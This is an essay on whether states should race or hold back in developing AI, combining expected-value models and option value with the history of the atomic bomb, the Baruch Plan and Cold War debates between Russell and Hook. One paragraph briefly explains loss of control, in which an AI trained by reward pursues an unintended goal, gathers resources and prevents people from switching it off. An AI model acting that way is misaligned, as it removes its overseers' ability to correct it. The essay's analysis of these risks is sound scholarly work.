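# Great-power rivalry and humanity's long-run options in decisions about AI

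## What is being weighed: national advantage, catastrophe and option value

A government can speed up the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to stay ahead of a rival state. If faster development is also less careful, the government adds to a risk that falls on everyone, including people in countries that take no part in the contest. Whether a state may accept such a risk, and how much the long-run future of humanity should count, is a question of ethics as well as strategy. The people who built the first atomic bombs faced a version of this question.

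Great-power competition is rivalry between the strongest states, today chiefly the United States and China, for military, economic and political advantage. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with general, human-level abilities. President Donald Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that many Americans believe a race is under way, but finds little evidence that China is racing.

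Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to lead, and restraint means accepting a slower pace to lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time, money and attention for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and to make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. A race could also end in war if one side came to believe that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage.

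### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm. Humanity might eventually recover from a disaster on that scale, so it would not necessarily be existential.

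Extinction is the plainest case of losing long-run options. Another is lock-in, in which something such as a regime or a set of values becomes practically impossible to reverse. A world government that watched everyone and that nobody could overthrow might keep billions of people alive for thousands of years, yet prevent nearly everything they would have wanted to try. Lock-in could also happen without a tyrant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that reckless AI development could fix the wrong values in place and leave a permanently second-rate world, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls a "mistopia".

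Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers usually expect it to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most such tasks. It could follow soon after, because AGI could do AI research, and each generation of systems could help build a better one. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They also report sceptics' reply that its effects would be slower to arrive, because even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

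A state that built superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, but this is disputed. If AI improves in many small steps, a country that is one step behind may still be able to defend itself, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that domination might require a gap of many steps. Such a gap would be hard to keep, because a rival could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them.

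Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and humans can no longer correct them. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. A system may therefore do well throughout its training and later pursue a goal they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a superintelligence could disempower people without being hostile to them. A state that races for a decisive strategic advantage would benefit from winning it only if the state still controlled the AI.

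### Comparing racing with restraint

A simple formula can hold most of these possibilities. Let x be the chance of an existential catastrophe if a state races, and y the chance if it holds back. Let a be the chance that the state ends up leading if it races and no catastrophe happens, and b the corresponding chance under restraint. A future led by the state itself counts as 1 and extinction counts as 0. On that scale, v is the value of a future led by the rival. Then:

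Value of racing = (1 − x)[a + (1 − a)v]

Value of restraint = (1 − y)[b + (1 − b)v]

In each line, the world must first avoid catastrophe. If it does, the outcome is worth 1 if the state leads and v if the rival leads. This scale resembles the one in an early model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes that model as one in which every competitor scores zero if there is a disaster.

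A rival regime that locks itself in would be an existential catastrophe on the definition above, but it belongs under v, not x or y, because the sum would otherwise count it twice. Giving one's own side a value of 1 only fixes the unit of measurement and does not mean that a future under that side would be good. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

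Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe (x = 0.15) and restraint 5% (y = 0.05), and the state has an 80% chance of leading if it races (a = 0.8) and a 50% chance if it holds back (b = 0.5). In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume the 15% figure for racing. They base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster of this magnitude. They warn that such surveys are very uncertain. The other three numbers are illustrative.

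With these numbers, racing is worth 0.68 + 0.17v and restraint is worth 0.475 + 0.475v, so racing is better only if v is below about 0.67.

| Value of a rival-led future (v) | Racing | Restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.595 | 0.238 | Racing |
| 0 | 0.680 | 0.475 | Racing |
| 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.618 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.903 | Restraint |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.950 | Restraint |

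A state that puts v at 0.3 thinks a rival-led future would lose most of what matters, so it does better to race even though racing triples the chance of catastrophe. A state that puts v at 0.9 thinks a rival's victory would lose little of what matters, and avoiding that loss does not justify the extra ten percentage points of risk. If the other numbers stay the same, restraint becomes the better choice once the risk of catastrophe from racing exceeds about 28% at v = 0.3, or about 8% at v = 0.9.

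A negative v means that a rival-led future would be worse than extinction. People sometimes attribute this view to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues discuss in connection with AI. But a state can accept a risk of extinction without preferring extinction to the rival's rule. In the example, a state has reason to race at v = 0.3, even though it would much rather live under the rival than see humanity die out. Only if v were negative would the state have reason to hope for the catastrophe once the rival was certain to win.

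Nobody knows v, but the formula needs only its average. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival-led future would be nearly as good as one's own, at 0.9, and a 20% chance that it would be a permanent tyranny worse than extinction, at −0.5. The average is 0.62, which is just low enough to favour racing. A modest chance of irreversible tyranny can therefore be enough to justify competing. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive strategic advantage, since other countries could resist and might catch up. In that case, v would be closer to 1.

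How bad extinction is also affects v. Roussel and colleagues give a safe victory the value 1, a safe defeat the value 1 − W and a catastrophe the value −C, so catastrophe can fall well below defeat. On the scale used here, v = 1 − W/(1 + C). If defeat is as harsh as they allow (W = 1) and catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good (C = 2), v is two thirds. Defeat is still worth 0 on their scale, but v is high because catastrophe is so much worse. For anyone who gives great weight to future generations, C could be far larger than 2.

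The answer also depends on how much restraint would lower the state's chance of leading and how much it would lower the risk of catastrophe. If holding back reduced the state's chance of leading only from 80% to 70%, racing would be better only for v below about 0.13. If the rival raced regardless, one state's restraint might cut the risk only from 15% to 13%, and then racing would be better for any v up to about 0.92. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They reject that assumption as unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, while a state that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence. Much of the disagreement over racing is about this factual question, whether a rival would race regardless, rather than the worth of the future.

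### Option value

The formula treats the decision as one that a state makes once, with all the knowledge it will ever have. A real government could also wait and decide later. Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open so that it can be made later with better knowledge, and the idea comes from the economics of the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed it for decisions that destroy something nobody can replace. (Arrow and Fisher's own name for it was quasi-option value, to set it apart from an older concept that depended on people's dislike of risk.)

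Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model of option value. A planner must decide whether to preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and learns the true benefits of each use only at the start of the second. Development is irreversible, so only a planner who preserves the land in the first period can use that information to pick the better use.

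An analyst who simply replaces the unknown future benefits with their averages will undervalue waiting. That method gives the better of two averages, whereas the planner who waits gets the average of the better results, and this can never be smaller. The difference is the option value:

Option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E is the average over what might turn out to be true, and "preserve" and "develop" are the benefits of each use in the second period. The result holds even for a planner who does not dislike risk and cares only about the average payoff.

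A small example illustrates the size of the effect. An irreversible act is worth +10 with a chance of 0.7 and −20 with a chance of 0.3. Acting now is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so if the choice is now or never, the planner should act. Now suppose the planner can wait one period and learn which result would follow, but the good result is then worth only 9. The planner will act only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.

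Waiting beats acting now by 5.3. The knowledge gained is worth 6, because it lets the planner avoid a 30% chance of losing 20. Waiting also subtracts 0.7, because it shrinks the good result, which has a 70% chance, by 1. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who study business investment, use "option value" for the whole benefit of being able to postpone, which is 5.3 here. Fisher argues that their measure and the environmental one are equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* rejects this and separates the value of new information from the value of postponement. The example supports the objection, because the new information is worth 6 and being able to postpone is worth 5.3.

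Delay is not valuable in itself. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on economic policy, option value requires the chance to gather new information as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If the planner in the example learned nothing by waiting and then acted anyway, the expected payoff would be 6.3 − 6 = 0.3, which is worse than acting at once.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann and Fisher point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that the 1974 result assumes "independent learning", in which knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption may not hold for AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that safety research needs advanced systems to study, and perhaps to do some of the research, so slower development would also mean slower learning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*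 (2026) examines the related problem of when to insert a fixed period of safety research into the development of ever stronger models. If research is equally productive at every stage and its findings carry over in full, the best time is at the start. Delaying it is better only when stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Even then it may not be better, because the models built in the meantime lack the protection that earlier research would have given.

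The planner in these models has no competitor. If there is a probability p that a rival acts first, and the waiting state then loses 5, waiting is worth 6.3(1 − p) − 5p. This is more than 1, the value of acting now, only while p is below about 47%. Waiting is still worth about 4 when p is 20%, but slightly less than zero when p is 60%. If the loss from coming second were 20 instead of 5, waiting would be better only while p stayed below about 20%. As Tan (2025) observes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the fear of coming second therefore reduces the value of waiting.

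Option value does not always favour the slower course. Building a superintelligence that nobody can control would end humanity's ability to choose, but so might a rival regime that nobody could ever remove. If waiting makes such a regime much more likely, it may eliminate some of the choices it was meant to keep open.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about an AI race often fail to separate what is rational for a state, what is best for humanity and what a state is permitted to do to others. These three questions can have different answers even when the facts are the same.

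The formula can be applied to a state's interests or to humanity's, but v will differ. A government that cares about its own security and influence might put v at 0.3, because it would lose nearly everything it values in a rival-led future. Someone who counts all people equally, including those not yet born, might put v at 0.9, reasoning that most of the world would live under another country's leadership either way and that even a flawed future could contain a great many worthwhile lives. With the numbers in the worked case, the government has reason to race, but humanity would do better if the government held back, even if both assessments use the same probabilities.

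If the rival would impose a permanent tyranny on the whole world, however, v might be very low for humanity but fairly high for a government whose leaders expected a comfortable settlement with the winner. Similarly, the loss of 5 in the option-value example is a real loss to the state that comes second, but humanity as a whole loses nothing to the extent that the rival gains what that state loses.

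Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the view that racing serves a nation's own interests. They distinguish this view from the claim that a nation morally ought to race. At least for those who count everyone's interests, the moral claim also requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world than its rival's. They think their arguments undermine both claims. But someone who accepts their case about national interest could still hold that a country should race at its own expense to save others from tyranny, so the moral claim needs its own assessment of how bad a rival-led future would be.

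A state might be wrong to race even if racing had the best expected result for humanity, because many of the people it would put at risk have not agreed to it. More than three quarters of the world's people live outside both the United States and China. They have no vote in either country's decision, but if a government races, the added ten points of risk in the worked case fall on them too. A good expected result does not usually entitle one person to gamble with another's life. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even when the odds of success are excellent.

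An act can also be permissible without being best overall. Most people believe that someone under attack may use force even if this puts bystanders in some danger, without first proving that the world will be better off for it. A state facing conquest might claim the same latitude. Whether that claim could cover a risk to everyone alive and everyone who might live later depends on how grave the threat is, how likely the harm is, and whether those exposed have agreed to the risk or could reasonably be asked to. The formula cannot settle this because it includes only outcomes and their probabilities, not who imposes a risk on whom.

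## 1942 to 1962: the atomic bomb and the choice between defeat and extinction

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to work on the theory of an atomic bomb powered by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The group also discussed a larger weapon, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released still more energy. Edward Teller, a member of the group, then asked what the same heat would do to the air.

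Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, a single explosion might set fire to the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry. Hans Bethe, who took part in the discussion and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, told John Horgan the story in 1991, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

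Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that one secret test could have caused this disaster without any war, and that a German test could have done so as easily as an American one. If the danger had been real, the United States could not have removed it by giving up its own project, and would even have had a reason to warn its enemy.

### The ignition calculation

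A nuclear fire in the air would spread only if each newly heated region produced more energy than it lost. The energy would come from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, which collide harder and fuse more often as they get hotter. But hot nuclei also share their energy with electrons, which give off radiation when a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the air. The physicists had to find out whether fusion could, at any temperature, produce energy faster than it was lost.

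Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the comparison in a report of August 1946, a year after the first bombs. Where they lacked data, they assumed the more dangerous case. For example, they supposed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could yield. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

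The margin was thin only at extreme temperatures. At 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as fusion supplied. No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The fast particles from each fusion travel about 57 metres, so a much smaller fireball would leak most of its energy. To heat a sphere of that radius, a bomb would have to split every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all its energy went into the air. The three physicists expected at most about 1% of the energy to go there. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, used about six kilograms of plutonium.

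In a very large fireball, the radiation would also take energy from electrons on its way out, which would increase the losses. This process is a form of Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered.

The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it left a remote possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way. It also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the air badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, the three physicists called for more work.

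Later work supported the report's conclusion. Measurements suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most about half as readily as the report assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out a spreading reaction in the air and the oceans. They calculated that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain, and that even then igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

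### Compton's threshold

Compton later recalled thinking, when Oppenheimer brought him the news, that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. He wrote this after the war, so he may not have used exactly these words at the time. But he clearly ranked defeat by one of the worst regimes in history above extinction, which means that v was greater than zero in the formula above.

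The number in this statement is less certain. It comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than about three in one million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck probably wrote three in a million, since Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist who revived the scare in 1975, and Bethe, who answered him, both used that figure.

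Accounts also differ on when Compton and Oppenheimer met. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, dates their meeting to July 1943 and says Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan from Los Alamos. Bethe placed the episode at Berkeley in 1942, and Ord gives the same year. The earlier date is more likely, since Bethe was there when Teller raised the question.

Ball doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. The memoir also sets a stricter condition than Buck's, because it accepts no level of risk. Compton writes there that the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

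Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in his reply to Dudley. He had been more guarded soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. (Teller was arguing for a hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the old risk look larger than the new one.)

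This dispute is partly about what the probability refers to. The laws of physics determine whether the air can burn, and Bethe was right that it cannot. But in 1942 someone could reasonably have asked how likely the calculation was to contain a mistake. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake and, if there was one, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the air would burn. The total risk would then be ten in a million, more than three times the threshold attributed to Compton.

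Ord thinks that a 1% chance of serious error was not far-fetched. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield five megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it reacted too, and the explosion was three times as large. Ord notes that they had spent longer on this calculation than on ignition and knew more about fusion by then. This is a good reason to distrust a tiny probability from a single calculation, but weaker evidence that the ignition result was fragile. A threefold error could have eliminated the 1.6 margin at 10 million electronvolts, but only an error by a factor of many millions could have let a wartime bomb heat enough air to that temperature. The greater worry was a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

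### What three in a million implies

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a government that accepted a three-in-a-million risk of extinction would have accepted an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The Second World War killed well over 20,000 people a day on average. For someone who counted only living people, a weapon that brought victory one day closer could have been worth that risk.

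Counting future people changes the result. If extinction also prevented 100 billion later lives, the same risk would add 300,000 lives to the expected loss. If it prevented a trillion, the risk would add three million, and even an extremely small chance of ignition would weigh heavily against the bomb.

The threshold also implies a value for v. Suppose the bomb raised the chance of Allied victory by ten percentage points, and that without it there was no risk of ignition. Then a decision-maker who refuses any risk above three in a million must put v at about 0.99997. This makes the loss in going from victory to extinction about 33,000 times as large as the loss in going from victory to Nazi rule. Such a ratio makes sense for someone who gives great weight to future generations. But Compton may simply have believed that no country was entitled to take such a chance with everyone's lives, without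 weighing outcomes in this way.

Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation, and the scientists who made it wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone whether the checking was thorough enough. He suggests that the project could at least have asked one team to study the problem independently and another to make the strongest case for stopping. In 1946 the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar worry about an underwater test, writing that to an outsider the arguments for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak.

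A similar question arose in Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission chain reaction might continue without stopping, and did not get a definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was not pleased at the thought of ruling over "a glowing star". Ball attributes Germany's failure to build a bomb to its scientists' doubts that they could deliver one in time to affect the war, and fear of a runaway reaction does not appear to have been the reason. Still, both sides had considered whether their weapons might destroy the world, and neither could check the other's answer.

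### The failure of international control

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, but the work went on. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, had already left after learning that there was no German bomb, but almost none of his colleagues followed him.

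The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent the next arms race. He wanted the Western allies to bring the Soviet Union into an arrangement for controlling the bomb before it was finished. According to Ord, Roosevelt saw some promise in the idea and sent Bohr to talk to Churchill, who dismissed it because he distrusted the Soviets.

After the war, the task was to stop states from building bombs without denying them the peaceful uses of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces this problem from 1944 to 1951. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and its board of advisers, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. They thought inspection alone would fail because the same mines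 and plants could supply both power stations and weapons programmes. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a government that wanted a bomb would first have to seize a plant, which would warn other governments. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries so that no state could gain a large lead by seizing those on its own soil.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

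The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing stocks before any controls. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, Moscow saw the American offer as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" of later disarmament. Under either sequence, one side had to give up something it could not easily get back. If the Soviets opened their territory and the deal collapsed, the Americans would keep what they had learned. The Americans would lose the means to enforce the deal if they destroyed their bombs first.

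The haggling went on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN's atomic energy commission ended in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, had much weaker powers. Better terms probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke. Oppenheimer thought both sides had missed a chance. Asked in 1965 about talks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have begun the day after Trinity.

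The political scientist Matthew Rendall examines this failure in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). In a summary of the article, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he argues that when leaders could most easily have acted on the danger, they did not agree on how grave it was. Many scientists and some politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, states had built their security around the weapons and found them hard to give up. Rendall calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone can be sure it needs controlling.

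The history of the bomb complicates the option-value argument for waiting. Better information did arrive, but by then a world without nuclear weapons had become much harder to choose. That option would have stayed open only if all the rivals had held back together.

Rendall also explains why states have kept nuclear weapons. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer but far more destructive if they happen. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to later ones, so keeping the weapons can look acceptable to each generation even though it is a bad choice overall. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a leader serving a four-year term would face a risk of about 4%, but the risk would be about 50% over 70 years and 87% over 200 years.

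Rendall expects that people will use nuclear weapons sooner or later and, on the present course, will eventually use them in large numbers. This follows only if the annual risk does not keep falling. If it began at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be about 18%. Rendall suspects AI could produce the same pattern of small, repeated risks, because the work of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions might never be finished.

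### Russell's case for an ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell is best known in this debate for preferring Communist rule to extinction. But in the first years after Hiroshima, his fear of a future nuclear war led him to support nearly the opposite policy.

Russell believed that only a world government could prevent such a war, and that the American monopoly on the bomb offered a brief chance to create one. In his October 1945 article "Humanity's Last Chance", he proposed a confederation led by the United States that the Soviet Union would be invited, and then pressed, to join. He thought war would be justified if it still refused after time to think. In 1946 he wrote that the West should apply pressure even at the risk of war, though he expected the Soviets to agree. In a 1948 letter to the American psychologist Walter Marseille, he now doubted that they would yield without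 a war. He accepted that one might devastate western Europe, but still thought the result would be worth it.

Concern for survival can lead to this conclusion, as a simple example shows. Suppose an ultimatum has a 70% chance of producing a world government peacefully and a 30% chance of starting a terrible war that humanity survives but that reduces the future's value by 5%. The ultimatum's expected value is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985. If letting both sides arm carries a 10% chance of eventual extinction, restraint is worth at most 0.9. The ultimatum is better because it lowers the risk of extinction, even without assuming that Soviet rule would be bad. The same reasoning reappears in later arguments that winning an AI race would protect the long-run future.

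The argument's weak points are its assumptions. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of western Europe before the bombing took effect. Even a victorious America would then have had to rule or supervise a hostile country of nearly 200 million people and keep every other state from building a bomb. A world government created by this war might have broken up, or become the permanent tyranny its supporters feared. If the threat failed, Russell's plan also meant the certain killing of millions of people to remove a danger that might never have materialised.

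In 1953 Russell denied having advocated a preventive war during this period, but in 1959 he told the BBC that he had favoured threatening one and did not repent of it. Scholars still dispute how far he was prepared to go. Russell maintained that circumstances had changed more than his aims had. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, threatening war meant threatening to destroy everyone, and could no longer make humanity safer.

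### Could Communist rule end?

Castle Bravo helped bring about that change in Russell's view. Its fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, which showed that a large nuclear war could kill people far from any target. In July 1955 Russell issued the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed a week before his death. It warned that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Bridgman and Rotblat were among the eleven signatories. The manifesto addressed its readers as members of the human species and did not ask them to take a side in the Cold War.

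In 1958 Russell took this thought further and argued, more contentiously, that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement on disarmament, the West should disarm alone, even if Communists came to rule the world as a result. He disliked Communism intensely, but he expected a Communist world to change in time, as earlier tyrannies had, whereas extinction would be permanent.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist turned firm anti-Communist, replied to Russell that year in the magazine *The New Leader*. Hook denied that survival was the highest value. He thought that people who would accept any terms to stay alive had already given up what made their lives worth defending. He also argued that Russell's public declaration might bring about the choice Russell dreaded, because a Soviet government that expected the West to surrender would have every reason to make threats.

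Hook returned to the subject in a 1962 *Partisan Review* symposium and also disputed Russell's forecast. Past tyrannies had fallen to foreign armies or to uprisings at home, but a Communist world government would face no foreign armies and would hold all the nuclear weapons. Hook claimed that this monopoly would make resistance impossible. If he was right, Communist rule could be as irreversible as extinction.

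Russell thought v was fairly high because he expected Communist rule to be a temporary loss. Hook had two separate reasons to put it lower: that life under such a regime would be degraded, and that the regime might never end. The second matters especially to anyone who cares about the distant future, because giving weight to that future supports Russell only if tyrannies end. Suppose that a year under Communist rule is worth a fifth of a free year, that the regime lasts 200 years, and that humanity would otherwise have 10,000 free years ahead of it. The loss is then 80% of the value of 200 years, or 1.6% of the whole, so v is 0.984. For someone who looks only 50 years ahead, v is just 0.2, because the regime lasts for all of those years. But if the regime never ends, v is 0.2 however far ahead one looks.

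History since then has not settled the disagreement. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after about 74 years of Communist rule, without being conquered and despite its nuclear arsenal. This fits Russell's expectation, but Communist parties still rule China and North Korea. The Soviet Union also competed with richer and freer countries, and its citizens could compare their lives with life abroad. A world government would have had no such competitors, so Hook's claim about a worldwide monopoly has never been tested. Recent writers have revived the claim with AI in place of nuclear weapons.

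Communist rule would not necessarily have made humanity safe from nuclear war either. In 1969 China and the Soviet Union, both Communist and by then nuclear powers, fought along their border. A Communist world with several centres of power might have lost its freedom and still faced the danger of extinction. A single world state could have avoided that danger, but it would also have been the kind of regime that Hook thought nobody could remove.

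The German philosopher Karl Jaspers refused to treat either danger as the lesser one. In *The Future of Mankind*, which appeared in German in 1958 and in English in 1961, he compared total destruction by the bomb with total rule by a regime that controlled every part of life. He wrote that the bomb would take away life, while total rule would leave people without a life worth living. If total rule did this completely and for ever, v would be zero or less. But Jaspers did not think that anyone could calculate the right choice or prescribe it in advance. He would not condemn people who risked everything for freedom, but he did not recommend it either. He hoped that facing both dangers together would change how people thought and acted, so that they would never have to choose between them.

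### A choice between probabilities

"Better Red than dead" compares two certain outcomes, but governments had to choose under uncertainty. A country might well avoid both war and defeat if it kept its nuclear weapons, and it might avoid conquest even if it gave them up. Hook thought that a firm West would most likely end up neither Red nor dead. Russell regarded disarmament by the whole West as a hypothetical last resort and spent most of his effort seeking agreements between the two sides, though he also campaigned for Britain to give up its own bombs.

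Suppose that if the West disarms, the chance of Communist world rule is 40% and the chance of extinction is 1%. If it keeps its weapons, the chance of Communist rule falls to 5%, but the chance of extinction rises to 5% in a hopeful case or 20% in a grim one. Avoiding both outcomes has a value of 1. These percentages are only illustrative.

| Value of Communist rule (v) | Disarmament | Deterrence with a 5% risk of extinction | Deterrence with a 20% risk of extinction |
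|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In the hopeful case, where deterrence carries a 5% risk of extinction, it is better than disarmament for any v below about 0.89. In the grim case, where the risk is 20%, it is better only for v below about 0.46. Someone who puts v at 0.6 should therefore choose deterrence in the hopeful case and disarmament in the grim one. So two people who agreed entirely about Communism could still disagree about disarmament, because they had different estimates of how likely deterrence was to fail.

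The choice also depends on how likely Communist rule was to be permanent. In the earlier example, v was 0.984 if Communist rule lasted 200 years and 0.2 if it lasted for ever. The probability-weighted average of the two falls below 0.89 once the chance of a permanent regime exceeds about one in eight. Hook could therefore have been right to favour deterrence even if Russell was right that Communist rule would probably end. But if deterrence carried a 20% risk of extinction, Hook would have needed the chance of a permanent regime to be about two in three.

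In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Kennedy's estimate was an impression, not a calculation, and a war might not have killed everyone. But if the chance of war was one in three, and a war had even a 10% chance of ending humanity, the crisis carried about a 3% risk of extinction, roughly 11,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

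## 1977 to 1986: nuclear deterrence, future generations and the right to impose risk

Russell and Hook disagreed mainly about which disaster would be worse. Philosophers who returned to the subject of nuclear weapons in the late 1970s also asked what a country may do to other people to avoid the disaster it fears. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gave one of the most influential answers in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He held that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians, however useful it would be, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill.

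### Supreme emergency

*Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists three conditions for the exception. The country must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose the war, and defeat must bring a catastrophe, such as extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights. Walzer's main example was Britain in 1940 and 1941, when it faced Nazi Germany without the Soviet Union or the United States and could attack Germany itself only by bombing. He thought Britain might then have been entitled to bomb German cities. Once its new allies had removed the danger of imminent defeat, the exception no longer applied, and he condemned the raids that continued until 1945.

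Nuclear deterrence fits these conditions badly, because a country practises it for decades, usually when nobody is attacking it. Walzer replied that nuclear weapons had made the emergency permanent. He reluctantly accepted deterrence, although it rests on a threat to kill millions of civilians. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes his reason: "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it". Carrying out the threat would be so terrible that making it seemed defensible by comparison. But this defends only the threat, and deterrence also creates some chance of a nuclear war. People who live under that risk have a complaint even if the war never comes.

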